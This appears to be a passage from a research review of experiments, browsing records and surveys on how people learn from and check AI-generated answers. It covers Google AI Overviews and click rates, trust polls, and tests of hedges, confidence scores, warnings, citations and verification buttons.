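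The order of the tasks may also have affected the ratings. According to Science News Explores, participants wrote their advice before they judged how much they had learned. People rate their understanding of a zipper lower after trying to explain it, and trying to advise a friend about gardening could have the same effect. To explain the gap between the groups, the effect would have to be larger after reading a summary than after reading a set of web pages. That would make sense if the people who read the summary ran out of things to say sooner.

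In Melumad and Yun's second experiment, which compared linked websites with a ready-made summary of the same material, the web users may have overrated their knowledge and the AI users may have been closer to the truth. Eliseev and Marsh's experiments suggest that searching in itself makes people feel better able to explain things. Overrating is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the strangers rated the web users' advice more highly without knowing how the web users felt. But self-reports alone can't show which group judged its own knowledge more accurately.

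These findings do not show that AI users are well calibrated. They reported learning less than another group, but they may still have overestimated how much they learned. A researcher could test this by giving people either a summary or its sources, asking how sure they are of the facts and how well they could explain them, and then testing their knowledge and explanations without the tool. If the account above is right, people who read the summary would be overconfident about the facts but fairly modest about their understanding. If they overrated both, the AI users in Melumad and Yun's experiments were probably modest because they had just struggled to write advice.

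### When AI raises test scores

Many classroom studies report that AI helps students learn. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025, which combine results from many studies. In all four, using language models was associated with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. There were also moderate gains in motivation, reasoning and independence, though one found that gains in independence were smaller and more fragile than gains in knowledge.

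*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled randomised trials and found that language models used as personal learning aids raised scores on theoretical knowledge by 0.53 standard deviations across 12 studies with 955 students. That gain would move an average student above about 70% of students without the aid. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.94, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

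Their prediction interval is more useful to a teacher because it estimates what the effect might be in a new setting. It ran from −0.81 to 1.88, so the same kind of tool could have a large negative effect in one course and a large positive effect in another. Under the usual assumptions for such an interval, the chance of a negative effect in a new course is about one in five. The positive average is therefore easily compatible with Melumad and Yun's negative result.

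The two kinds of research also test different uses of AI. A trial of a learning aid typically adds AI to a course that still has lectures, textbooks and exams, while Melumad and Yun replaced the sources with an AI summary. A tool can improve learning when added to a course even if students would learn less by using it instead of doing the reading.

Unlike a summary, a good tutor asks the student to try first, gives a hint when she gets stuck and checks whether she can do the next problem alone. In Stadler and colleagues' terms, this reduces the effort wasted on finding the right page but keeps the effort of making sense of it, while a summary reduces both. A chatbot can tutor or summarize, but by default it usually answers the question.

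An experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics supports this distinction. As Ma and colleagues summarise it, unrestricted AI help could improve students' performance while they had it but harm their performance when they later worked alone, and safeguards designed to protect learning reduced the harm. More generally, a student who does well with a chatbot may have learned the material or may have learned to use the chatbot, so researchers need to test students without it to find out which.

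Melumad blames passive use, not the technology, according to Wharton's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?*. Daniel Oppenheimer, the psychologist who studied the effects of needlessly long words, takes a similar view of her results in Science News Explores. He thinks people could get some of the benefits of web search by following a chatbot's links or checking its facts, but that they don't naturally use the tool as well as they could.

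### What the sources add, and who needs them

Readers who go to the sources can compare them. If two pages disagree about whether a customer can return a product, a student has to ask which rule is newer or which one covers her case. A summary may have settled that question without mentioning it. The best evidence for this comes from the students who had both ChatGPT and a search engine, though it covers only what they did while they still had the tools.

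Sources also contain information the reader did not know to ask for. A cook who opens the USDA's page to check one sentence about thawed chicken may see the advice on power failures beside it. This is in principle the clearest advantage of reading the sources, but no experiment here isolates it. Most of what surrounds the answer on a web page is also of no use to the cook and takes up her limited attention.

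The case for having people assemble answers themselves is strong but easy to overstate. People thought harder when they did this and usually produced more with the answer, but some of the work, such as closing cookie banners, doesn't improve understanding. Students who used AI and search together scored higher than those who only searched, and took less time.

Evidence on memory is the most limited. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, people who wrote essays with a language model were worse at quoting from them a few minutes later, and felt less ownership of them, than people who used a search engine or no tool. But people can be expected to forget sentences they didn't compose, so we can learn little from this about what they remember from an answer they have read. Digital Today reports on an eight-day experiment by researchers at Georgia Tech, the University of Michigan and elsewhere, in which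 people who looked things up with ChatGPT may have learned less than people who used Google. Eight days is long for this research, but too short to show how a year of using AI answers affects a student.

For many questions none of this matters, because the person asking has no reason to build up knowledge of the subject. She may only need to convert ounces to grams, recall a film's director or check a rule that she will use once. An expert who already knows the context that the summary leaves out also gains little from reading the sources. Reading them is more worthwhile for someone who will have to explain the answer to others, apply it to cases it doesn't mention or notice when it has gone out of date. The cook with one chicken to refreeze can rely on a correct AI answer, but if she is about to run a restaurant kitchen, she should read the food safety guidance itself, perhaps with a chatbot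 to explain the hard parts.

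## Records of behaviour and surveys: whether people check AI answers

In everyday use, people seldom open the sources behind an AI answer when nobody asks them to. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked a link inside it on 1% of visits. Yet many Americans say in surveys that they are wary of AI, and few rate its answers as highly accurate. This mismatch is real but smaller than it looks, because people may check an answer without clicking its links, and those who express the most doubt are often not the ones who use chatbots.

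### Clicks after an AI summary

The 900 US adults in the Pew study let an app record the web addresses they visited in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

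This comparison can't show that the summaries caused the difference. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "usda" wants a website and has to click, but someone who asks how long chicken keeps in the freezer may not need to, because the preview text under an ordinary link can contain the answer. Pew also had no record of the results pages people had seen, so it ran the searches again in April and assumed that those producing a summary then had produced one in March.

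Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the cause with a randomised experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group used Google as usual. Google produced an overview, or would have done, for about 42% of searches across the two groups.

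| Searches | Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an overview | Outside links clicked per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| With an overview | Searches with no click | 72% | 54% |
| Overview at the top of the page | Outside links clicked per search | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down | Outside links clicked per search | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Without an overview | Outside links clicked per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |

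Overviews reduced clicks on outside links by 38%, or 39.8% in Agarwal and Sen's later revised analysis. When Google produced no overview, the two groups behaved much the same, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. But Google decides where to put them, so the searches with overviews further down the page may have been different kinds of searches.

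Most of the searches that showed an overview and ended without a click would have ended that way anyway. Out of 100 searches, 72 ended without a click when an overview appeared, compared with 54 when it didn't, so the overview accounts for about 18 of the 72.

People in this experiment clicked on something in 28% of searches with an overview, about three times the 9% that Pew's figures imply. Pew counted a click only if the next address a person visited matched a link it found when it repeated the search weeks later, so it probably missed some clicks. The extension recorded clicks as they happened, so its figure is better. However, its users were paid research participants on desktop computers, and people on phones may click less.

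Clicks can also fall without people checking less, because people who see no overview usually click to get an answer, not to test one they already have. The clicks that remain when an overview is present are more relevant to checking. The 28% is roughly an upper limit on how often people checked an overview by opening a page from the same results, because it includes people who ignored the overview or wanted more detail. Links inside the overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

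People could also have checked an overview by running another search. Over two weeks, those who had overviews made about five more searches than those who didn't, on an average of 98, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. It gives no sign that people ran more searches to check the overviews, or that easy answers led them to ask more questions.

Google has claimed that the remaining visits are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they opened or how often they left immediately. If overviews had removed only idle clicks, the remaining visits should have been longer.

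Removing the overviews made no measurable difference to how satisfied people were with Google, how good they thought its information was, or how easily they found things. More than 95% noticed no change or were unsure. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visits away from websites without improving the user's experience. The ratings support this, but the researchers did not test whether either group came away with more correct answers. Earlier experiments give little reason to think people would notice such a difference themselves.

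For a third group, the extension sent every search to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. This group clicked even fewer outside links, 0.36 per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches in the control group. But many people dropped out or installed other extensions to get around AI Mode, so the figure applies only to those willing to tolerate it.

### Chatbot users and the rest of the web

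People who take up chatbots seem, if anything, to visit a wider range of websites. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) used browsing records from comScore's large US panel. They compared 4,394 people who began using a chatbot regularly between August 2023 and January 2024 with people who had not yet started. The new users visited more different websites each week once they started, and the increase lasted for several weeks, though it shrank. Their use of search engines also rose at first and then declined, but these estimates are too noisy to support a firm conclusion.

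People may start using a chatbot because they have a complicated task, such as planning a move abroad, that would have led them to visit more websites anyway. Gholami and colleagues raise this possibility, which is hard to rule out when the people in the records chose when to start.

The researchers also examined more detailed records from 226 Chrome users, which included the questions people typed. Chatbot users visited an average of 20.8 sites in browsing sessions that combined a chatbot with a search engine, 17.1 in sessions with only a search engine, and about six in sessions with only a chatbot. Much of this difference reflects session length. After the researchers adjusted for that and for differences between people, combined sessions included about two more sites than search-only sessions, and chatbot-only sessions did not differ reliably from search-only sessions.

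These records don't measure checking directly. Users visited an outside website within five minutes after 70% of their chatbot questions, compared with 64% of their searches. But the website could have been a source, a shop or the document into which the user was about to paste the answer. The order in which people used the tools is a little more informative. In sessions that included both a chatbot and a search engine, 60% of the final switches were to the chatbot and 40% were to the search engine. That 40% would include people who looked up a chatbot's answer on Google and stopped there, but also people who had given up on the chatbot. People therefore seem to end on the chatbot more often than they go on to check its answer.

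Gholami and colleagues further argue that chatbots spread visits over a wider range of websites than search engines do. They measured concentration by squaring each site's share of the visits and adding the squares. A score of 1 means every visit went to one site, and two equally popular sites give 0.5. The average was 0.674 after searches by people who didn't use chatbots, 0.644 after searches by people who did, and 0.639 after questions to chatbots. Nearly all of the difference is therefore between the two groups of people rather than between the tools.

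Another of their findings appears to contradict the experiment on AI Overviews. People visited more sites in search-only sessions where an overview appeared (17.2) than in those where none did (12.1). But a session counted as having an overview if one appeared even once, and sessions with many searches are more likely both to include an overview and to cover many sites. Adjusting for session length and query type reduced the difference to about two sites. Agarwal and Sen's experiment is the better guide to how an overview affects clicks because it used random assignment. People who skip a click on one search may still spend the time saved on other websites.

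### What people say about trust and accuracy

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half (49%) used chatbots, and 60% said they read AI summaries at the top of search results. While 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive one. Respondents were much more positive about their own use, with 28% of all adults saying chatbots made them better informed and 5% saying chatbots made them less informed. That 28% is equivalent to more than half of chatbot users.

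People who get health information from chatbots rate it higher for convenience than for accuracy. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* reports on a survey of 5,111 adults in October 2025. Among those who got health information from chatbots, 48% called it highly convenient and 18% called it highly accurate, while 23% called it not too accurate or not at all accurate. By comparison, 65% of people who got information from doctors and other health professionals called it highly accurate.

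The following June, a Pew survey of 3,488 adults asked how helpful such information was. Among users, 47% found it extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). These results need not conflict with the earlier ones, because people can find an answer helpful for being quick, free or easy to follow while thinking it only fairly accurate.

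Gallup asked recent users whether they trusted the accuracy of AI health information. About a third trusted it strongly or somewhat, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026).

In May 2026, KFF (2026), a health research organisation, asked 2,480 US adults how confident they were that they could tell true from false health information from AI tools or chatbots, and 56% were very or somewhat confident. In KFF's 2024 poll, 56% were *not* confident that they could tell what was true in information from chatbots. That question wasn't limited to health, so the apparent rise in confidence may partly reflect the change in wording. The more recent respondents may well be overrating themselves, because readers in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

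People are particularly sceptical of news from AI. The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveys almost 100,000 people in 48 markets each year. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of that year's report, found that just 20% trusted news from AI chatbots. Across several of these surveys, people's answers depend heavily on how much they use the technology.

| Survey and view | Heavier users | Lighter users or non-users |
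|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute: trust news from chatbots | 44% of users | 17% of non-users |
| Pew: chatbot health information is highly accurate | 45% of those who get it often | 13% of those who get it sometimes or rarely |
| KFF: can tell true from false chatbot health information | 69% of monthly users | 51% of occasional users and non-users |

Experience may make people more trusting, or the trusting may use chatbots more. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two.

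### What people say about checking

Pollsters ask about trust much more often than about checking. KFF suggests that confidence in telling true from false may be why few people verify what they read. But its figures, such as the 36% who usually follow up with a doctor or other health professional, come from people who get health information from social media, so they don't measure how often people check chatbots.

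In 27 markets, the Reuters Institute asked people who got news from chatbots how often they clicked through to the original sources. Only 9% of all respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they clicked through always or often. That is well over a third of users. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes the figure from the report as 42%.

Of those who clicked through from chatbots, 51% said they wanted more detail, compared with 59% of those who clicked through from search engines. Chatbot users were more likely than search users to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source, so doubt seems to play a larger part in chatbot users' clicks. A third of those who used chatbots for news also asked them to assess how reliable a news source was. This checking produces no click, but it relies on the same system that may have made the mistake.

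### Why doubt leads to so few clicks

Part of the gap exists because surveys of the public and records of clicks cover different people. Many people who distrust chatbots avoid them. According to Kikuchi and colleagues, 21% of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited. The public as a whole therefore looks warier than chatbot users, whose clicks would count as checks. This explains less of the gap for search summaries, which appear whether or not anyone asks for them.

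Wariness about AI in general may also have little to do with trust in a particular answer. A person can fear what AI will do to jobs over 20 years and still believe what it tells her about thawing chicken. Agarwal and Sen's data allow a more direct test, because participants rated their trust in AI-generated information online from 1 to 5 before the experiment. Those who gave a 4 or 5 clicked on about 0.10 fewer links per search than the rest when an overview was visible, and about 0.02 fewer when the extension hid it. This pattern is consistent with distrust leading people to look past an overview, but the change in the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

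Even the less trusting participants clicked much less when an overview was there, by about 0.19 links per search. The drop was reliably larger among people who were comfortable using AI tools (about 0.28 links, against 0.15 for the others), so comfort with AI may matter more than belief in its accuracy.

Polling by KFF in early 2026 found a similar split between worry and behaviour over privacy. Of those who had uploaded personal medical information to an AI tool, 65% said they were concerned about the privacy of such information. These people presumably decided that the answer was worth the risk.

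Low stakes could often explain why people don't click on sources. Many everyday searches must produce answers that aren't worth checking, but neither browsing study sorted clicks by how much was at stake. If this explanation is right, people should open sources more often after an overview about a drug dose than after one about a football score. It can't explain every case, because people also use AI for serious questions. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 25% of US adults had used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

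Most questions to chatbots are not quick factual ones. Gholami and colleagues classed about two thirds of the conversations in their records as seeking information. Of those, around 60% asked for explanations and only about 4% were simple factual questions. Explanations are harder to check with one click than single facts.

People may also say they check more often than they do. If "often" means at least half the time, and 42% of chatbot news users do click through often, at least 21% of these users' answers should lead to a click, even if the rest never click. Pew recorded clicks on the links inside Google's summaries on 1% of visits. The gap suggests overreporting, but the first figure is for keen news readers using chatbots and the second is for people searching Google for anything. The Reuters Institute warns that poor memory and the wish to give a respectable answer may distort its figures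 in either direction. To measure overreporting, researchers would have to ask people how often they click and then record what the same people do, which none of these studies did.

Browsing records miss some kinds of checking. A cook may compare an answer with what she remembers from a food hygiene course, read the previews of the results below it or ask her sister. She may also disbelieve the answer and close the page without doing anything further. In all these cases, her browsing record looks the same as that of someone who believed the answer.

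### Effects on public knowledge

Websites receive fewer visits because of AI Overviews. Across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, including those without an overview, people who used Google as usual clicked on about a fifth fewer outside links than people whose overviews were hidden. Gholami and colleagues cite two studies which found that, after ChatGPT's release, activity fell on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead may get a faster answer, but nobody else can read or correct it.

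It is much less clear whether the public now knows more or less. People who would never have opened a web page learn something from a correct summary, but those who now read three sentences instead of two pages may learn less. Click counts include both groups as searches without a visit. In surveys, 28% of adults say that chatbots help keep them informed, but this is only their impression, and the experiments on search and understanding give good reason to distrust it.

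Agarwal and Sen argue that publishers who lose visits also lose advertising and subscriptions, and may eventually produce less of the material that AI summaries depend on. Their two-week experiment could not test this, because it changed only what a few hundred people saw and did not affect the publishers' business. Neither they nor Gholami and colleagues tested what people knew at the end. Measuring the effect on knowledge would take repeated tests of large groups, some with AI answers and some without, over months or years, and people who can go without AI answers are getting harder to find.

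## Tests of remedies: hedged wording, warnings, citations and checking

People seldom open the sources behind an AI answer, so researchers have tried adding hedges, warnings, confidence scores, links and buttons that check a claim. The gains have mostly been small. First-person hedges and links to good sources helped people reject wrong answers more than right ones, as did a short warning in one experiment. Confidence scores did not make people more accurate, and even irrelevant links can raise trust in an answer.

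### Better judgement or more caution

A remedy could cut overreliance by making people doubt everything, so a fair test must also count how often they reject right answers. Pak and colleagues did this in their experiment on polite chatbots. They gave 120 students 30 hard multiple-choice questions and help from a simulated chatbot, which was right on 21 questions and wrong on nine. Some students saw ordinary chatbot wording, and others saw versions with polite phrases such as "with respect".

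The researchers separated sensitivity (also called discrimination) from bias, or how readily students accepted answers of either kind. Politeness raised sensitivity only from 0.79 to 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It raised bias from 0.10 to 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher means more cautious. By these figures, the polite chatbot mainly made students warier.

These figures may contain an error, though. Pak and colleagues report that students accepted 62% of the polite chatbot's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Even if those students had correctly answered every question on which they rejected a wrong answer, they would have averaged only about 67% on the quiz, but they averaged 69%. The figures are consistent if both percentages are shares of all 30 questions. Students would then have followed 89% of the polite chatbot's right answers and 67% of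 its wrong ones, compared with 91% and 83% for the neutral chatbot. AUC, calculated from these shares, would be 0.61 for the polite chatbot and 0.54 for the neutral one. The students would have been much worse judges than the paper suggests, but politeness would have helped them more.

Students who used the polite chatbot found the quiz more mentally demanding, so they may have read the chatbot's unusual phrasing more carefully. That advantage could fade as students got used to the politeness. All the students also learned immediately whether each of their answers was right, which chatbot users rarely find out.

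### Saying "I'm not sure"

The opening words of an answer can strongly affect whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's", 68% that began "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All four figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements for each phrase, so the difference between "fairly sure" and "pretty sure" may be only four judgements. The difference between "certain" and "not sure" is far too large to be due to chance. The paper also found that human raters dislike uncertain text.

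Hedges had a much smaller effect in an experiment that put them into full answers. In September 2023, 404 American online workers answered eight yes/no medical questions and could search the web. One group had no AI. A second saw answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. The other two groups saw the same answers, but some opened with a hedge. One group's hedges were in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other's were impersonal, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

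People without AI got 74.2% of the questions right, and those who saw the chatbot's unaltered answers got 63.9%. First-person hedges raised accuracy to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges, accuracy was 67.9%, which was not reliably better than with no hedge.

The researchers compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group to see whether hedges helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the group shown first-person hedges, people followed 92% of right answers without a hedge and 89% of those with one. For wrong answers, the figures were 56% and 48%. The hedges therefore reduced overreliance more than justified reliance, and AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.71. Impersonal hedges lowered reliance on right answers by 12 points and on wrong ones by 15, so they mostly made people doubt hedged answers, whether right or wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence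 than the overall accuracy figures.

The hedges helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, even though they were a poor guide to which answers were wrong. This is most likely because they prompted people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people said they had used their own web search on 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Hedges that matched the model's confidence should work better, as Steyvers and colleagues found in their simulation, because they would also help people see which answers to look up.

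The same kind of phrase reduced reliance to 4% in one study but barely reduced it in the medical experiment. This may be because participants in the medical experiment had to choose between yes and no and could not say "I don't know", the natural response to a hedge they cannot resolve. People forced to choose may submit an answer they would not otherwise rely on, especially when a paragraph of reasons follows the hedge.

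First-person hedges made people less inclined to use the system (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 for those who saw no hedges). A developer competing for users therefore has some reason to prefer a confident-sounding chatbot, even if a hedged one leaves people better informed.

### Confidence scores

A score could in principle give readers more information than a vague "I'm not sure". Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted the design of the medical experiment to test three ways of displaying such a score. The 192 participants were Americans who had a degree and did not work in medicine. Each saw eight answers from a small version of GPT-4o, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web.

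One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. A third group saw individual words shaded in red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them. The last group saw no scores.

| Display | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.66 |
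| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.61 |
| Diagram of arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.65 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 0.66 |

None of the displays reliably changed how well people separated right answers from wrong ones, and none made them more accurate. Shading words increased agreement with the AI by about six points for both right and wrong answers, although the researchers had hoped for more careful use. Word probabilities are an unreliable guide to truth because a model can split probability between "large" and "big" while giving high probability to the words of a false claim. Readers who see a mostly unshaded paragraph may therefore assume it is accurate.

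The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and they searched the web less often (25% against 34%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people assess an answer without leaving the page, but it didn't make them more accurate. Those who saw it were less confident in their final answers, which is some improvement because they were wrong about a third of the time.

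The researchers deliberately kept the model's own confidence scores, which were often too high for wrong answers. The experiment is therefore a fair test of displaying an existing model's scores, but it can't show what effect good scores would have.

Even a good confidence score would need explaining to users. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and found that they disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings in a single interview. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to.

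Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person judged one invented exchange about gardening, mathematics or medicine, in which the chatbot was right or wrong. Some exchanges came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". Confidence and source indicators had a small effect on first impressions, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers regardless of the indicator.

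In the interviews, people said they would forgive a wrong answer more easily if the chatbot had marked it as low-confidence. The experiment showed little sign of this, since the label no longer had an effect once people knew the outcome. A company that honestly labels its doubtful answers may therefore get less credit for it than the interviews suggest.

### Warnings

Most chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. It is easy to add, but because it accompanies every answer, readers can't use it to identify which ones to doubt. It can help only if it leads them to apply knowledge or attention that they otherwise wouldn't.

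Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested such a notice with 419 people. For each of 54 questions, they had GPT-3.5 write a correct answer, a slightly false one and a wildly false one. For one question, the correct answer said something was white, the slightly false one said it had a "pale violet hue", and the wildly false one said it was neon green and a secret of the world's space agencies. Each participant rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind. Half the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

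| Answer | Rating without warning (1 to 5) | Rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Slightly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Wildly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in false answers without changing belief in correct ones, so it helped people tell the two apart. The rating gap between correct and slightly false answers grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points. People still missed most of the subtle errors, calling slightly false answers inaccurate only 32% of the time with the warning and 25% without it. With the warning, people disliked false answers more but were no less likely to "like" or share them.

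This is encouraging, but two thirds of the answers were false, so a person who reads the warning and then sees a neon-green object soon learns to take the warning seriously. When the same warning appears under a hundred mostly correct answers, people learn that they can ignore it.

A German experiment in October 2023 appears at first to contradict Nahar and colleagues. The 508 participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a conversation in which a fictitious chatbot called ChatAI discussed the risks. Half of them also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered their view of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the smallest effect the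 researchers had decided in advance to count.

Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about whether they had received any information on the chatbot's sources, but excluding them did not change the result. Participants' general attitude to chatbots was far more closely related to their ratings than the disclaimer was.

The two experiments are more consistent than their headline results suggest. The sunscreen chatbot gave only correct answers, and Nahar and colleagues' warning had no effect on correct answers either. A good warning should leave trust in correct answers unchanged. The sunscreen experiment shows that its disclaimer did not cause blanket distrust, but it included no false answers, so it can't show whether the disclaimer would have helped people reject them.

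In February 2024 the same research team showed the sunscreen information to another 1,059 people and told them it came from either ChatAI or a human scientist. People rated the scientist as more trustworthy than ChatAI (5.64 against 5.11 out of 7) and the information as more credible when it was attributed to the scientist (5.38 against 4.96). The researchers had expected people to prefer the chatbot because machines seem free of personal bias. Naming a scientist as the source evidently affected trust more than the disclaimer had. But the text was the same for both sources, so the difference had nothing to do with its quality, and a company could just as easily add a professor's name to a wrong answer.

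### Links that people see and links that people open

A reader who opens a link may find that the source contradicts the answer, but just seeing the link may lead her to assume that somebody has checked.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, separated the two by giving some people random links. They invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions each on any topic. They cut the answers to three sentences and showed them with no citations, one or five. Some people got links to pages that a Google search had found for the answer. Others got links drawn at random from those for earlier participants' questions, so an answer might cite an unrelated page.

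Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, so some of them noticed the difference. Five citations did not increase trust more than one did.

People accepted most answers without looking at the citations. They inspected a citation, by using the mouse to display its web address, for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (just under 10%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42%) inspected at least one. People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they inspected. Inspecting a link may have revealed a problem, or people may have inspected citations for answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation because they see trust as a willingness to leave something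 unmonitored. Their experiment did not score whether the answers were right, so it shows how citations affect trust but not whether they help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from August 2024 in which 308 Americans answered eight hard yes/no questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. All the links led to real, relevant pages, most of which were accurate.

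| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.45 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.48 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.53 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.52 |

The first row is below chance because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible. Explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links raised reliance on right answers and lowered it on wrong ones, as a remedy should, but people with links were still barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

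When Theta was wrong, links also raised people's average confidence in their final answers (5.43 out of 7, against 4.92 with nothing added), even though fewer people were misled. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that links reassure people.

The benefit was greater for those who opened the links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them and about 20% for those who had none. However, people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a source. People opened sources 26% of the time in the experiment but 64% of the time in a preliminary study where they described their thoughts aloud to a researcher, so they seem to know they should check.

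Whether a chatbot should therefore leave out the explanation and give only links depends on how accurate it is. If people behaved as they did in this experiment but Theta were right 95% of the time, those given only links would reach the right answer 0.95 × 73.4% + 0.05 × 31.8% = 71% of the time, and those also given an explanation would reach it 77% of the time. With an AI this accurate, the gain from accepting more right answers outweighs the harm from accepting more wrong ones. An answer with links but no explanation is also shallow unless the reader opens the links.

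Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. People followed the contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident on three questions, so something else about those questions could explain part of the difference. Still, 70% is a high rate for claims that a reader could refute with one division. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions for readers.

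### Buttons that check an answer

Another approach is to build a one-click check into the chatbot. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues said they might skip sources when in a rush. In the same researchers' survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, 95% said they verified answers some of the time, mostly by searching online or looking at the AI's own sources. Only 14 people said they always did.

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested verification tools in the experiment on conversational chatbots that McVerry describes. They told 477 participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant picked a question from a list and received a false answer, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. People trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar think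 this is because a tailored, chatty reply weakens people's usual belief that machines lack human intuition.

Each participant also had one of four set-ups: no verification tool, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, an optional button that showed whether evidence backed the answer, or the same button with a click required before they could go on. The icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so. A similar share of people in Ding and colleagues' experiment inspected at least one citation, but they saw ten answers, while Liao and Sundar's participants saw only one.

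People who choose to click may differ from those who don't, and this alone could produce a gap in trust. Suppose the button has no effect, and that of 100 people, 50 sceptics rate the answer 3 out of 7 and 50 trusting people rate it 5. If 40 sceptics and 10 trusting people click, those who clicked average 3.4 and those who didn't average 4.6, so the button would appear to have lowered trust by 1.2 points.

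The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click, whatever their attitude. Comparing that whole group with the group that had no tool would show the effect of the check itself, but McVerry's article does not give that result separately.

Another limit is that every participant received false information, so a tool that made people distrust everything would have scored as well as one that helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. To count as improving discrimination, the button would also have to maintain or raise trust in right answers. A working fact-check should do that by confirming them, but this depends on how often the check is wrong.

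### Leaving the page

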